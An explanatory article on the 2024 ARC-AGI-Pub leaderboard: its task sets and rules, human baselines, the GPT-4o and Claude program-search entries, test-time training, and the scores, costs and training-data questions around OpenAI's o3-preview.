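# ARC-AGI-Pub: the 2024 leaderboard for frontier models on ARC-AGI, its scores, and the predictions it tested

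## What was ARC-AGI-Pub, and how did it score a model?

ARC-AGI-Pub was a leaderboard for AI systems that solve small visual puzzles. ARC Prize, a nonprofit founded in April 2024 by the AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, opened it that June alongside its main competition, which offered prize money and ran offline on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. ARC-AGI-Pub had no prize money and was meant for systems that the Kaggle contest barred, mainly large commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which run on their makers' servers and which outsiders can use only over the internet.

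The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize calls it ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence", and the 2019 set has been called ARC-AGI-1 since a second version came out in 2025.

### The tasks and who can see them

A task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, and a test input whose output is missing. In an invented example, three inputs each show several blue outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the matching outputs, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the broken ones are unchanged. The test input is a larger grid with new outlines in new places, and the solver has to draw the whole output, choosing the grid's dimensions and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.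 The next task has a different rule, perhaps about symmetry or counting, so solving this one is little direct help.

A language model usually gets the grids as text, with numbers standing for the colours that people see, and has to write its answer the same way. ARC-AGI-Pub allowed two attempts at each test input, one fewer than in Chollet's original procedure.

ARC-AGI-1 has four sets of tasks, and a score means little without the name of the set.

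| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Anyone | Practice; the easier tasks |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | The original ARC-AGI-Pub score |
| Semi-private | 100 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | Verifying ARC-AGI-Pub scores |
| Private | 100 | A few trusted people | Scoring the Kaggle contest |

The public evaluation tasks and their solutions have been on the code-sharing site GitHub for years, and AI companies train their models on data from GitHub, so a model may have seen the answers. ARC Prize added the semi-private set in June 2024 to avoid this problem, but testing a commercial model still means sending the tasks to that company's servers. In its *Official Testing Policy*, as of late 2026, ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the data but acknowledges that some could still leak, which is why the set is called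 "semi-private".

ARC Prize meant the three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but found while setting up the leaderboard that they are not. The program that won the first ARC contest in 2020, by an entrant called icecuber, solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones. The commercial models that ARC Prize tried also did worse on the unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) lists possible causes: small samples, models that had seen the public tasks, solutions fitted too closely to them, and miscalibration. Chollet's explanation of the private set's difficulty, which a commenter quoted under Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), favours miscalibration. He said that nobody had calibrated the sets against each other, that the public one has more easy tasks, and that the private one was made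 last. Icecuber's result fits that explanation fairly well, because the program contains no language model that could have memorised the public tasks from GitHub. Its author could still have tuned it to those tasks, so the 22-point gap is not a clean measure of the difference in difficulty.

### What people score

ARC Prize set its Grand Prize threshold at 85% on the private set, and people still tend to quote 85% as the figure for human performance, though the evidence for it is weak. At the launch, ARC Prize equated the target with the average person's score on the public evaluation set. After a reader objected, ARC Prize's *Day 1 Update* (2024) withdrew the claim within about a day, because the published human tests had used only the easier training set. The published figure was 83.8%, from a selection of 40 training tasks. In December an entrant was still writing that people easily get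 85% on a batch of 400 tasks.

In September 2024, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) provided much better data. The study covered all 800 public tasks, with 1,729 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person got five tasks from either the training or the evaluation set, with no time limit and up to three attempts per task, and learned after each attempt whether it was right. About ten to twelve people tried each task. With two attempts, the number ARC-AGI-Pub gave a model, people averaged 72.6% on the training set and 60.2% on the public evaluation set. A third attempt raised these averages to 76.2% and 64.2%.

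The evaluation figure is uncertain because 242 of the 946 people who started on those tasks left before finishing. The two-attempt average would be 52.4% if every missing answer had been wrong and 65.4% if every one had been right. Neither extreme is likely, and even the higher one is well below 85%.

An average crowd-worker fails roughly two in five evaluation tasks. Yet 790 of the 800 tasks were each solved by at least one person within three attempts, and LeGris and colleagues point out that an eleventh person might have solved a task that ten people failed. The private set has been tested on only a tiny human sample, with scores of 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, repeats these scores. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can mean about 60% or about 98%, depending on whether it refers to a typical crowd-worker or a very good solver, and the two figures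 come from different task sets.

### Why there was a second track, and its rules

The Kaggle contest gave each entry up to 12 hours on one P100, an ageing graphics processor, with no internet connection. Entrants could therefore use downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 3, but not GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude. This restriction was the most common complaint after the launch, and ARC Prize responded to it in two ways.

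The ban on internet access protected the private tasks. A program that can call an outside server can also send the tasks there, and after that nobody could be sure that a later entrant had not seen them. The limit on compute was meant to keep the contest from rewarding brute force. With a data centre, one could solve ARC-AGI by listing elementary grid operations and trying every combination until one reproduced the examples. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so by his definition such a search would not deserve its high score. ARC Prize also acknowledged a practical reason, that Kaggle's hosting imposed its own limits and the organisers had to choose a cutoff.

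That left open how well the world's best models would do. ARC-AGI-Pub launched in beta with the prize on 11–12 June 2024, and ARC Prize's blog index dates its official introduction to 27 June. Entrants could use the internet and any publicly available commercial model, but their code had to be open so that ARC Prize could rerun it and others could build on it.

ARC-AGI-Pub limited each entry's running costs to $10,000 instead of limiting its hardware. The cost of training a model did not count. Renting a P100 for the Kaggle contest's twelve hours costs about $10, so entries could use roughly a thousand times as much compute. ARC Prize put $150,000 into a verification fund, which would refund up to $2,500 of the cost of rerunning an entry that beat the record by at least 1%. It deliberately set the refund below the spending limit to make entrants economise.

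The launch announcement does not specify whether the $10,000 had to cover one set of tasks or both. The clearest evidence from 2024 that it covered both comes from Jeremy Berman, an entrant who held the record for part of that December. He wrote in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that he had 12 hours and $10,000 for 500 challenges. That is the 400 public evaluation tasks plus the 100 semi-private ones, or $20 a task. (He also says that 400 of the 500 are not on the internet, which swaps the two sets.) The first published costs of o3-preview, the OpenAI model that took the record later that month, are also consistent with one budget for both sets. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a price of $6,677 for the 400 public tasks. At the same price per token, the unit of text by which companies charge, the semi-private run would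 have added about $2,000, for a total of about $8,700.

### The check against overfitting

ARC Prize ran each entry on both sets and compared the scores. If a system had memorised the public tasks, or its author had tuned it to them, its score should drop on unseen tasks. From the first day ARC Prize asked for "good score agreement", and its testing policy now requires the two ARC-AGI-1 scores to be within 10 percentage points of each other.

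Icecuber's program scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one, so it fails the 10-point rule by a wide margin. ARC Prize showed it at the launch as an example, partly to calibrate the new set. A joint entry by researchers at MIT and Cornell also fails, with 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private one, a gap of 15.3 points. ARC Prize still listed that entry in second place in December 2024, and its *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the entry as verified and doesn't mention the gap. Either the organisers weren't applying the 10-point figure strictly in 2024 or they made an exception.

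The rule is also very lenient for low-scoring models. GPT-4o passed easily even though its score fell by nearly half, from 9% on the public tasks to 5% on the semi-private ones. A system that scores below 10% on the public set cannot fail by scoring lower on the semi-private set.

During 2024, ARC Prize changed its headline score from the public evaluation set to the semi-private set. In July, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024) explained that the ARC-AGI-Pub score was the one on the public evaluation set, and that the semi-private set served only to catch solutions hardcoded to the public tasks. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) still put the public score first and labelled the semi-private score "Verification Score". By 18 December, the semi-private score was the headline. Reports from different months can therefore give different scores for the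 same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21% in the summer was its public score and its 14% in the winter was its semi-private score, so the drop does not mean the model got worse. The average person's 60.2% should be compared with the public scores, since the people in that experiment never saw the semi-private tasks.

### How precise a score was

Moving the headline to unpublished tasks made it harder to inflate and also made it noisier, because there are only 100 of them. Suppose the tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and a system would solve a share *p* of the pool. On a draw of *n* tasks its score then has a standard error of

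√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a score of 43% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 100) ≈ 0.050, or 5 points. For 75.7% it is about 4 points. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, which gives a range of 33% to 53% for the first score and 67% to 84% for the second. On the 400 public tasks the errors would be half as large. These ranges don't include variation between runs, which also matters because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

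The minimum gain for a refund, one point, therefore meant solving about one more task. Comparing two systems on the same 100 tasks is often more reliable than their separate margins of error suggest, because the difficulty of the sampled tasks affects both, but a lead of one task is still no evidence that the new record-holder is better.

By the same arithmetic, if a system solves about half of each set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 5.6 points. Even if the sets were equally hard, an honest entry would break the 10-point rule about 7% of the time. The MIT and Cornell gap is nearly three standard errors, which is too large to be chance alone. Some of it must come from the public set being easier. But the other two program-writing entries near the top of the final table, by Berman and Greenblatt, had gaps of 5 and −1 points, so difficulty probably does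 not explain all of it, and it is reasonable to suspect some overfitting to the public tasks.

### What replaced it

In 2025 ARC Prize kept an open leaderboard outside the prize competition and scored entries on the semi-private set. On 4 November 2025 it announced the current scheme, ARC Prize Verified, in which only results on the hidden tasks count as official and a panel of outside academics reviews the testing method. The allowed gap between public and semi-private scores is still 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, but only 3 for ARC-AGI-2, whose sets ARC Prize calibrated more carefully.

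ARC Prize still has a $10,000 cap, but now applies it to each run on the semi-private set. That allows $100 a task for the 100 tasks of ARC-AGI-1, five times what Berman had. Outsiders now have less access. ARC Prize chooses which commercial models to test, normally only those from companies whose model services bring in more than $10 million a month. Independent entrants post to a separate community leaderboard, where ARC Prize checks a result only if it looks extraordinary.

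## How high did the models of 2024 score, alone and with added search?

On their own, the commercial models of 2024 solved few of the tasks. ARC Prize gave each one the same simple prompt, with no search or tools around it, and by September 2024 it had these baseline scores:

| Model | Semi-private | Public evaluation | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
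| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

o1-preview and o1-mini were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That takes time. o1-preview needed 70 hours for the 400 public tasks, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 30 minutes. (The averages in the table imply a ratio of 14 to 1, not 140 to 1, and ARC Prize does not explain the difference.) The extra time bought little. o1-preview drew level with Claude on the public tasks, and its four-point lead on the semi-private ones is well within the margin of error.

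Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, but it scored 14%, the same as R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Claude's score is easy to overlook because GPT-4o is usually used to represent all the models that came before reasoning models. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), for example, calls GPT-4o's 5% "the pinnacle of years of pure LLM scaling" and contrasts it with 15–20% for the newer reasoning models. Claude seems to have been an exception among non-reasoning models, since in 2025 ARC Prize measured only 5.5% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

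OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. A 20 December list by Mike Knoop, reproduced in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), has o1 at 32% on its high setting and the more expensive o1 Pro at about 50%. The list mixes task sets, with the public score for o1-preview (21%) but the semi-private score for GPT-4o (5%). ARC Prize's January analysis is a better source for o1 because all its scores are semi-private. In that analysis, o1 scored 20.5% on the low setting, 31% on medium and 35% on high, at $0.43, $0.79 and $1.31 a task.

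### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent about six days and around $40,000 on getting more out of GPT-4o. He asked it for Python programs instead of answers. A computer can run a program on a task's examples and see whether it produces the right outputs, but nobody can check a guessed answer to the test input without knowing the solution. For each task, Greenblatt's system went through five steps:

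1. It showed GPT-4o the grids both as images and as text. The text gave coordinates for every cell, listed the connected shapes of each colour and, where input and output had the same size, listed the cells that changed. GPT-4o needed this help because it could not read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12.
2. It added worked examples with handwritten step-by-step reasoning, which brought the prompt to about 30,000 tokens. There was one set of examples for tasks where the grid keeps its size and another for the rest.
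3. It collected about 5,000 programs from GPT-4o and ran them all on the task's examples.
4. Unless at least 32 programs already fit every example, it picked the 12 nearest misses, showed GPT-4o how their outputs differed from the correct ones, and asked for repairs. It collected about 3,000 of these, most of them for the closest misses.
5. It ran the programs that fit every example on the test input and submitted the three most common outputs.

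Greenblatt tested the system on 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks, separate from the ones he had used for tuning. He also reported how far it got with parts missing:

| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| All four prompts, plus repair | 8,160 | 50% |

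Better prompts added about five points. Repair added 13 by solving about a fifth of the tasks that were still unsolved, and Greenblatt wrote that he was surprised by how much it helped.

He also found that accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each doubling of the number of programs. Starting from the 34% at 2,048 programs, accuracy with *k* programs and no repair is roughly

34% + 3 × log₂(*k* / 2,048) percentage points.

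At three points per doubling, going from 34% to 50% without repair would take 16 / 3 ≈ 5.3 doublings, or about 83,000 programs per task. Greenblatt estimated 100,000 from the fitted line. With repair he needed about 8,000, so letting GPT-4o see its mistakes had about the same effect as sampling twelve times as many programs. If the 3,040 repairs had been fresh programs, they would have added only about two points.

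We would expect a line like this if the tasks vary enormously in difficulty for the model. GPT-4o might write a correct program once in ten tries for one task and once in a hundred thousand for another. If the tasks are spread fairly evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of tries solves roughly as many new tasks as the previous doubling.

It also means that the number of programs needed soon becomes impractically large. If repair always rescues a fifth of the failures, an assumption Greenblatt himself called dubious, then reaching 70% takes about 2 million programs per task by his estimate. By the same arithmetic, reaching 85%, the Grand Prize threshold, takes more than 100 million. ARC Prize gives the 100 million figure as the reason brute search would not beat the benchmark. It also pointed out that OpenAI had published a curve of the same shape for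 o1 on a mathematics contest, though the slopes of such curves can differ a lot. On ARC-AGI-1, o1 gained 14.5 points when it used about three times as many tokens, or nearly nine points per doubling. That number is rough because it comes from only three settings and 100 tasks, but longer reasoning seems to have been a much better use of compute than more programs from GPT-4o.

### From 50% to 43%, and the argument about the record

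When ARC Prize opened its leaderboard later that month, Greenblatt's entry had 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one. The entry used 2,048 programs per task instead of the roughly 8,000 in his own test, and two attempts at each answer instead of three. ARC Prize also ran it on different tasks. Greenblatt had already found that losing the third attempt lowered his score from 50% to 48%. The cut in programs is about two halvings, or about six points on his fitted line. These two effects together account for the whole drop to 42%, but the exact match is partly luck, because he had fitted the line without repair and his 50% had a standard error of five points.

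GPT-4o scored a point higher on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, so it is unlikely that memorising the public tasks explained most of its result. The two scores are too noisy to rule out a modest effect.

Greenblatt claimed "SoTA" (state of the art) in the title of his post, and readers soon challenged the claim. He had compared his 50% with a previous record of 34%, but that record came from the private set, which he had assumed was about as hard as the public one. One commenter pointed out that the system that scored 34% had scored 52% on the public set, and another put the best public score at 60% or more. Greenblatt conceded the point, wrote that he would not have claimed a record had he known, and added a note to the post.

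Greenblatt still thought it reasonably likely that the older system was overfitted to the public tasks. His entry came first on the semi-private set with 43%, against 17% for icecuber's program, whose public score was only three points below his. But MindsAI, the team then leading the Kaggle contest, was not on the leaderboard, and its leader, Jack Cole, reported a higher public score than Greenblatt's 42%. Greenblatt had the best verified result on ARC-AGI-Pub, but it was still unknown whether he had the best system.

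### Letting the programs evolve

Jeremy Berman, co-founder of a start-up called Params, started from Greenblatt's post and reused one of his prompts and several of his grid formats. His main changes were to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to replace the single round of repair with several rounds of selection, modelled on biological evolution.

Berman's system first has Claude write 50 programs. If any program reproduces every example, the system stops, which saves money on easy tasks. Otherwise it has Claude write 200 more and ranks them all by how many example grids they get exactly right, breaking ties by the number of correct cells. The ten best become parents, and Claude writes ten revisions of each. Two more rounds follow, each with five parents and five revisions per parent. The system then picks the two best programs from all rounds that give different answers and submits both answers.

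Selection of this kind can discard a good idea. Berman describes a task with three examples, where 30 programs solve the first two and a single program solves the third. If the ten best programs become parents, all ten will come from the 30, and the idea that solved the third example will be lost. Berman therefore added a second track that puts several programs into one prompt, including at least one that solves each example, if any program does. He kept both tracks because these combined prompts are long and expensive, and models process long prompts less reliably.

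With up to 500 programs per task, a quarter of what Greenblatt's leaderboard entry used, the system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set and 58.5% on the public one. Claude's baseline scores were 14% and 21%. (A score out of 100 tasks can have a decimal because some tasks have more than one test input, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* in December 2024.)

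It is hard to tell how much of this came from evolution. Berman had about $3,000 in credits for experiments and ran one sizeable comparison, on 60 of the easier training tasks. Four generations of 50 programs solved 45 of them, and one generation of 200 solved 42. Even if the four-generation run solved every task the other run did plus three more, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about a quarter of the time. Greenblatt's gain from repair is better evidence that models can improve on their own near misses. Berman's ten-point lead over Greenblatt doesn't show that Berman's search was better, because he also used a better model, Claude, whose baseline score was nearly three times that of Greenblatt's GPT-4o.

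Berman's record lasted two weeks before o3-preview beat it, as he recalled in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that a method similar to his doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and reached 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Retraining a model for each task

Greenblatt and Berman searched through the outputs of unmodified models, while the joint entry from MIT and Cornell used test-time training, which updates the model's weights.

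*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes the MIT half. If a task has three examples, the system can hide the output of one and use the other two as examples, which makes a small practice task with a known answer. Each example can take a turn as the hidden one. Flipping or rotating the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples gives more practice tasks, up to 250. The system trains a small set of extra weights on these, starting with a new set for each real task. It then answers several flipped and rotated versions of the real question, undoes the flips and rotations in its answers, and chooses among them by vote.

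On 80 public evaluation tasks, this let a very small model solve about six times as many tasks. The gain depended on how closely the practice suited the task. Without the flips, rotations and colour swaps, the model solved 55% fewer tasks, and with one set of extra weights shared across all tasks, it solved 24% fewer. A larger version, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, reached 53.0% on the whole public set.

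The Cornell researchers, led by Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis, had trained two models on the same made-up tasks, one to write programs and the other to draw the output grid directly. The models solved different tasks. Programs did better when a rule needed exact computation or combined several ideas, while direct drawing did better with fuzzier visual patterns. The two teams' methods therefore complemented each other. Akyürek and colleagues reached 61.9% on the public set by adding program search to their own method. They described this as matching average human performance, which LeGris and colleagues measured at 60.2% on the same tasks.

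ARC Prize reports that the joint entry improved after training on 400,000 synthetic tasks. It scored 62.8% on the public set but only 47.5% on the semi-private one, so the comparison with people holds at most for the public tasks. The joint entry still finished ahead of Greenblatt's, which used a large commercial model.

### The offline contest got just as far

The Kaggle contest ended 2024 at almost the same level, with about a thousandth of the computing budget. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. MindsAI scored the 55.5% but could not win because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects took first prize with 53.5%. Both teams relied on test-time training.

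Berman's 53.6% and the ARChitects' 53.5% come from two hidden sets that may differ in difficulty. Icecuber's program offers one of the few ways to compare the sets. It scored 17% on the semi-private set, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its third benchmark, gives its 2020 score on the private set as about 20%, under rules that allowed three attempts. This limited evidence suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. Berman's 58.5% on the public set doesn't show that he was ahead of the Kaggle teams, because that set is easier than either hidden set. With 100 tasks in each hidden set, the difference between two scores of this size has a standard error of about seven points, so a real lead of several points in either direction would be easy to miss.

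The thousandfold difference in compute covers only running costs. The test-time-training teams did much of their work beforehand, by training small models on large numbers of ARC-like tasks. Greenblatt and Berman did no training and paid for general-purpose models by the token. The Kaggle entries were far cheaper to run, but the scores don't show which approach was cheaper overall.

Mitchell was surprised that the methods of 2024 did so well, and a bit disappointed. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she argues that ARC appealed to her because a solver should need hardly any training on this kind of puzzle, only a few examples of each rule, and little computation. Training on synthetic tasks, multiplying the examples and generating thousands of candidates each went against one of those assumptions. The MIT and Cornell entry did all three. Greenblatt and Berman went against only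 the assumption about computation, but they used a great deal of it. Search can also solve many of these puzzles without a language model. ARC Prize estimates that brute force can solve 50% or more of ARC-AGI-1.

But the entries did not all fail on the same tasks. According to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of the low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set by December 2024, about 25 points more than the best of those entries alone.

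## What did o3 score in December 2024, and did the result hold up?

OpenAI presented o3, a new reasoning model, in a broadcast on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize joined the broadcast to announce that an early version, now known as o3-preview, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, where Berman's record was 53.6%.

ARC Prize tested the model at two levels of compute, which OpenAI chose. The model worked through each task 6 times at the lower level and 1,024 times at the higher level. Each run-through is called a sample.

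| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | Not given |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | Not given |

Only the run that scored 75.7% met the $10,000 cost limit, and it entered the leaderboard in first place. The 87.5% score was above the Grand Prize threshold of 85%, but that prize was for cheap, open-source systems running offline on the private set.

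The lead over Berman was 22.1 points. If we treat the two scores as independent draws, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.757 × 0.243 / 100 + 0.536 × 0.464 / 100) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 points. The lead is more than three times that, with a 95% range of roughly 9 to 35 points, so chance alone can't explain it.

o3-preview also did much better than the average person in the experiment by LeGris and colleagues, who got 60.2% on the public evaluation set with the same two attempts. But even with 1,024 samples it failed about 34 of those 400 tasks, and ARC Prize described the failures as straightforward for people. Willison picked out one in which the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn every rectangle that a line crosses blue. He thought the solution was obvious.

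### What 172 times the compute bought

On the semi-private set, o3 used the extra compute to make more samples per task, not longer ones. Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both the smaller run (33.5 million tokens / (100 tasks × 6 samples)) and the larger run (5.7 billion / (100 × 1,024)). The larger run used 170 times as many tokens but took only about ten times as long per task, so o3 must have made many of the samples in parallel.

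ARC Prize puts the increase in compute at 172-fold, or about 7.4 doublings. The score rose by 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. That is about half of what Greenblatt gained from doubling his number of programs, and far less than the nearly nine points per doubling that o1 gained from longer reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair to o3-preview, which started from a much higher score and had fewer tasks left to gain. The extra samples roughly halved its failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The gain on these 100 tasks is only about two standard errors, but the 8.7-point gain on the 400 public tasks is nearly four, so more samples almost certainly helped.

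The larger public run doesn't fit the pattern. Its 9.5 billion tokens average 23,000 per sample, half as many as in the smaller public run. The total is almost exactly what 512 samples per task would have used at the smaller run's rate. ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either the model made half as many samples as the table lists, or the token count is wrong.

More importantly, it is unclear how the system chose the two answers that the rules allowed from its 1,024 samples. ARC Prize released the prompt and the model's attempts from the high-compute test, but its report does not describe the selection method, and OpenAI seems never to have published it. o3-preview reasoned in ordinary language, so unlike Greenblatt's and Berman's systems it had no programs to test on a task's examples.

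The simplest way to choose among the samples would be a vote. Suppose the model finds the right grid in one sample out of five, and its wrong grids are all different. With six samples, the right grid appears at least twice, and so stands out, only about a third of the time. With 1,024 samples, it appears about 200 times and wins easily. A vote can therefore solve tasks that the model gets right only occasionally, but it fails if the model makes two particular mistakes more often than it finds the right answer. A second model could instead grade the samples and pick out a right answer that appeared only once. Chollet presumed that o3 used such a grader. If he was right, the 87.5% reflects the grader's performance as well as that of the model that produced the answers.

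### What the runs cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so every published cost is a token count multiplied by some other price, which ARC Prize has changed twice. The original $6,677 for the smaller public run works out at $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, on 24 March 2025, and to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, on 10 December 2025. At first, ARC Prize gave no costs for the high-compute runs because OpenAI had not set a price.

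The current table mixes two of these prices. The semi-private costs of $2,680 and $456,000 and the $760,000 for the larger public run all match a price of $80 per million tokens. The $66,772 listed for the smaller public run is ten times the original figure and implies about $600 per million. That figure is almost certainly left over from the March version. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880.

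Here are the two 6-sample runs at all three prices, with the missing figures filled in from the token counts:

| Price used | Per million tokens | Semi-private run | Public run | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $2,010 | $6,677 | $8,687 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $20,100 | $66,772 | $86,872 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | $8,880 | $11,560 |

ARC Prize's report still puts the cost of the 75.7% run under $10,000. At the original price, o3-preview met that limit whether it applied to each set or to both together. At the March price, it would have exceeded it either way, since the semi-private run alone would have cost twice the limit. At the current price, each run is within the limit, but together they exceed it by $1,560. Berman's account of his budget suggests that the limit covered both sets. If so, o3-preview would narrowly exceed it on ARC Prize's latest figures.

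Disqualifying the entry for that would be harsh, because ARC Prize judged it at the price available in December 2024. The more serious problem is applying a dollar limit to an unreleased model. Berman had to pay what Anthropic charged, but o3-preview had no price of its own, so its place on the leaderboard depended on which model's price ARC Prize used instead.

The high-compute runs were far over the limit at any of these prices. Willison estimated that the public one cost $1.15 million by multiplying $6,677 by 172. Based on its published token count, that run cost about half as much, $570,000, at the December 2024 price. At the current price, all four runs together would cost about $1.2 million. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task, while o3-preview cost about $27 a task with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024.

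### The practice tasks in the training data

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 easier tasks. Critics have objected that this makes the score less impressive. The announcement disclosed the training in its first sentence, which describes o3 as "trained on the ARC-AGI-1 Public Training set", and Willison (2024) quoted that sentence the same day.

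o3's use of the training set is a weak objection to its leaderboard entry, because that set exists for practice. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the training tasks as designed to expose solvers to all the basic concepts that the other tasks need. Each hidden task has its own rule, so memorising 300 solutions would not solve the semi-private tasks. Other entrants, such as the MIT and Cornell teams, also trained on ARC-like tasks.

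The objection is stronger against the comparison with earlier models. ARC Prize compared o3-preview's score with 0% for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o and called the difference a step-function increase in capability. Some of that increase could have come from practice at reading grids as text, looking for the kinds of rules that ARC's designers like, and writing out exact answers. Akyürek and colleagues got a sixfold gain from test-time training, which shows that practice can matter a great deal. But OpenAI's training was less closely targeted, so its effect may have been much smaller.

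Testing the same model without the ARC tasks in its training would settle the question. ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it had not yet done this, and no such result has appeared since. OpenAI didn't give details of the training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the training data differently, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that means 750 of 1,000 tasks. These would have to include most of the public evaluation set, which would make the 82.8% and 91.5% scores worthless. The phrase is probably loose shorthand for the more specific December statement.

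The scores are not evidence that o3-preview had memorised the evaluation tasks. It scored 7.1 points lower on the semi-private set than on the public one with 6 samples, and 4 points lower with 1,024. Both gaps are within ARC Prize's 10-point limit, and the public set is somewhat easier anyway. A leak of the semi-private tasks is harder to rule out, because ARC Prize had already sent them to OpenAI's servers when it tested GPT-4o and o1-preview. There is no evidence that OpenAI kept or used them.

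### The o3 that people could use

ARC-AGI-Pub was for publicly available models, but o3-preview was never made public. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was a different model. The released o3 could process images, which o3-preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included some of the public tasks from the web. Users also could not give it as much compute as o3-preview had used.

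It scored much lower, with ARC Prize measuring 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium score is slightly too low, because the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised the score to only 60%.

At the high setting, the model returned no answer for most tasks. It answered 37 tasks, 82% of them correctly, but this score isn't comparable to o3-preview's 75.7% because those 37 were easier than the full set. ARC Prize found that answers returned earlier were more often correct, and that weaker models also tended to fail the unanswered tasks. ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard.

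The December result was a misleading guide to the o3 that OpenAI later sold. The released model scored at least 15 points below the headline December score and more than 25 below the high-compute score. The gap doesn't make the December score wrong, because that score came from a different model using more compute.

The released o3 also provides some evidence about the training-data objection. It scored 53%, compared with 35% for o1 on its high setting, and matched Berman's result without added search. So OpenAI's reasoning models had improved a good deal without direct training on ARC tasks. o3-preview scored about 23 points higher than the released o3. That gap could come from the ARC training, the extra compute, the product tuning or the different underlying model, and we can't separate these effects from the two scores alone.

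### When released models caught up

Released models took most of 2025 to reach o3-preview's lower score of 75.7%. The Decoder reported about 68% for xAI's Grok 4 and 65.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 that summer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been the first released model to match the lower score without added search, in November 2025. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports 75% for Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.49 a task, and 87.5% for a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer.

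| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Grok 4 | Summer 2025 | about 68% | about $1 |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | November 2025 | 87.5% | probably $44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

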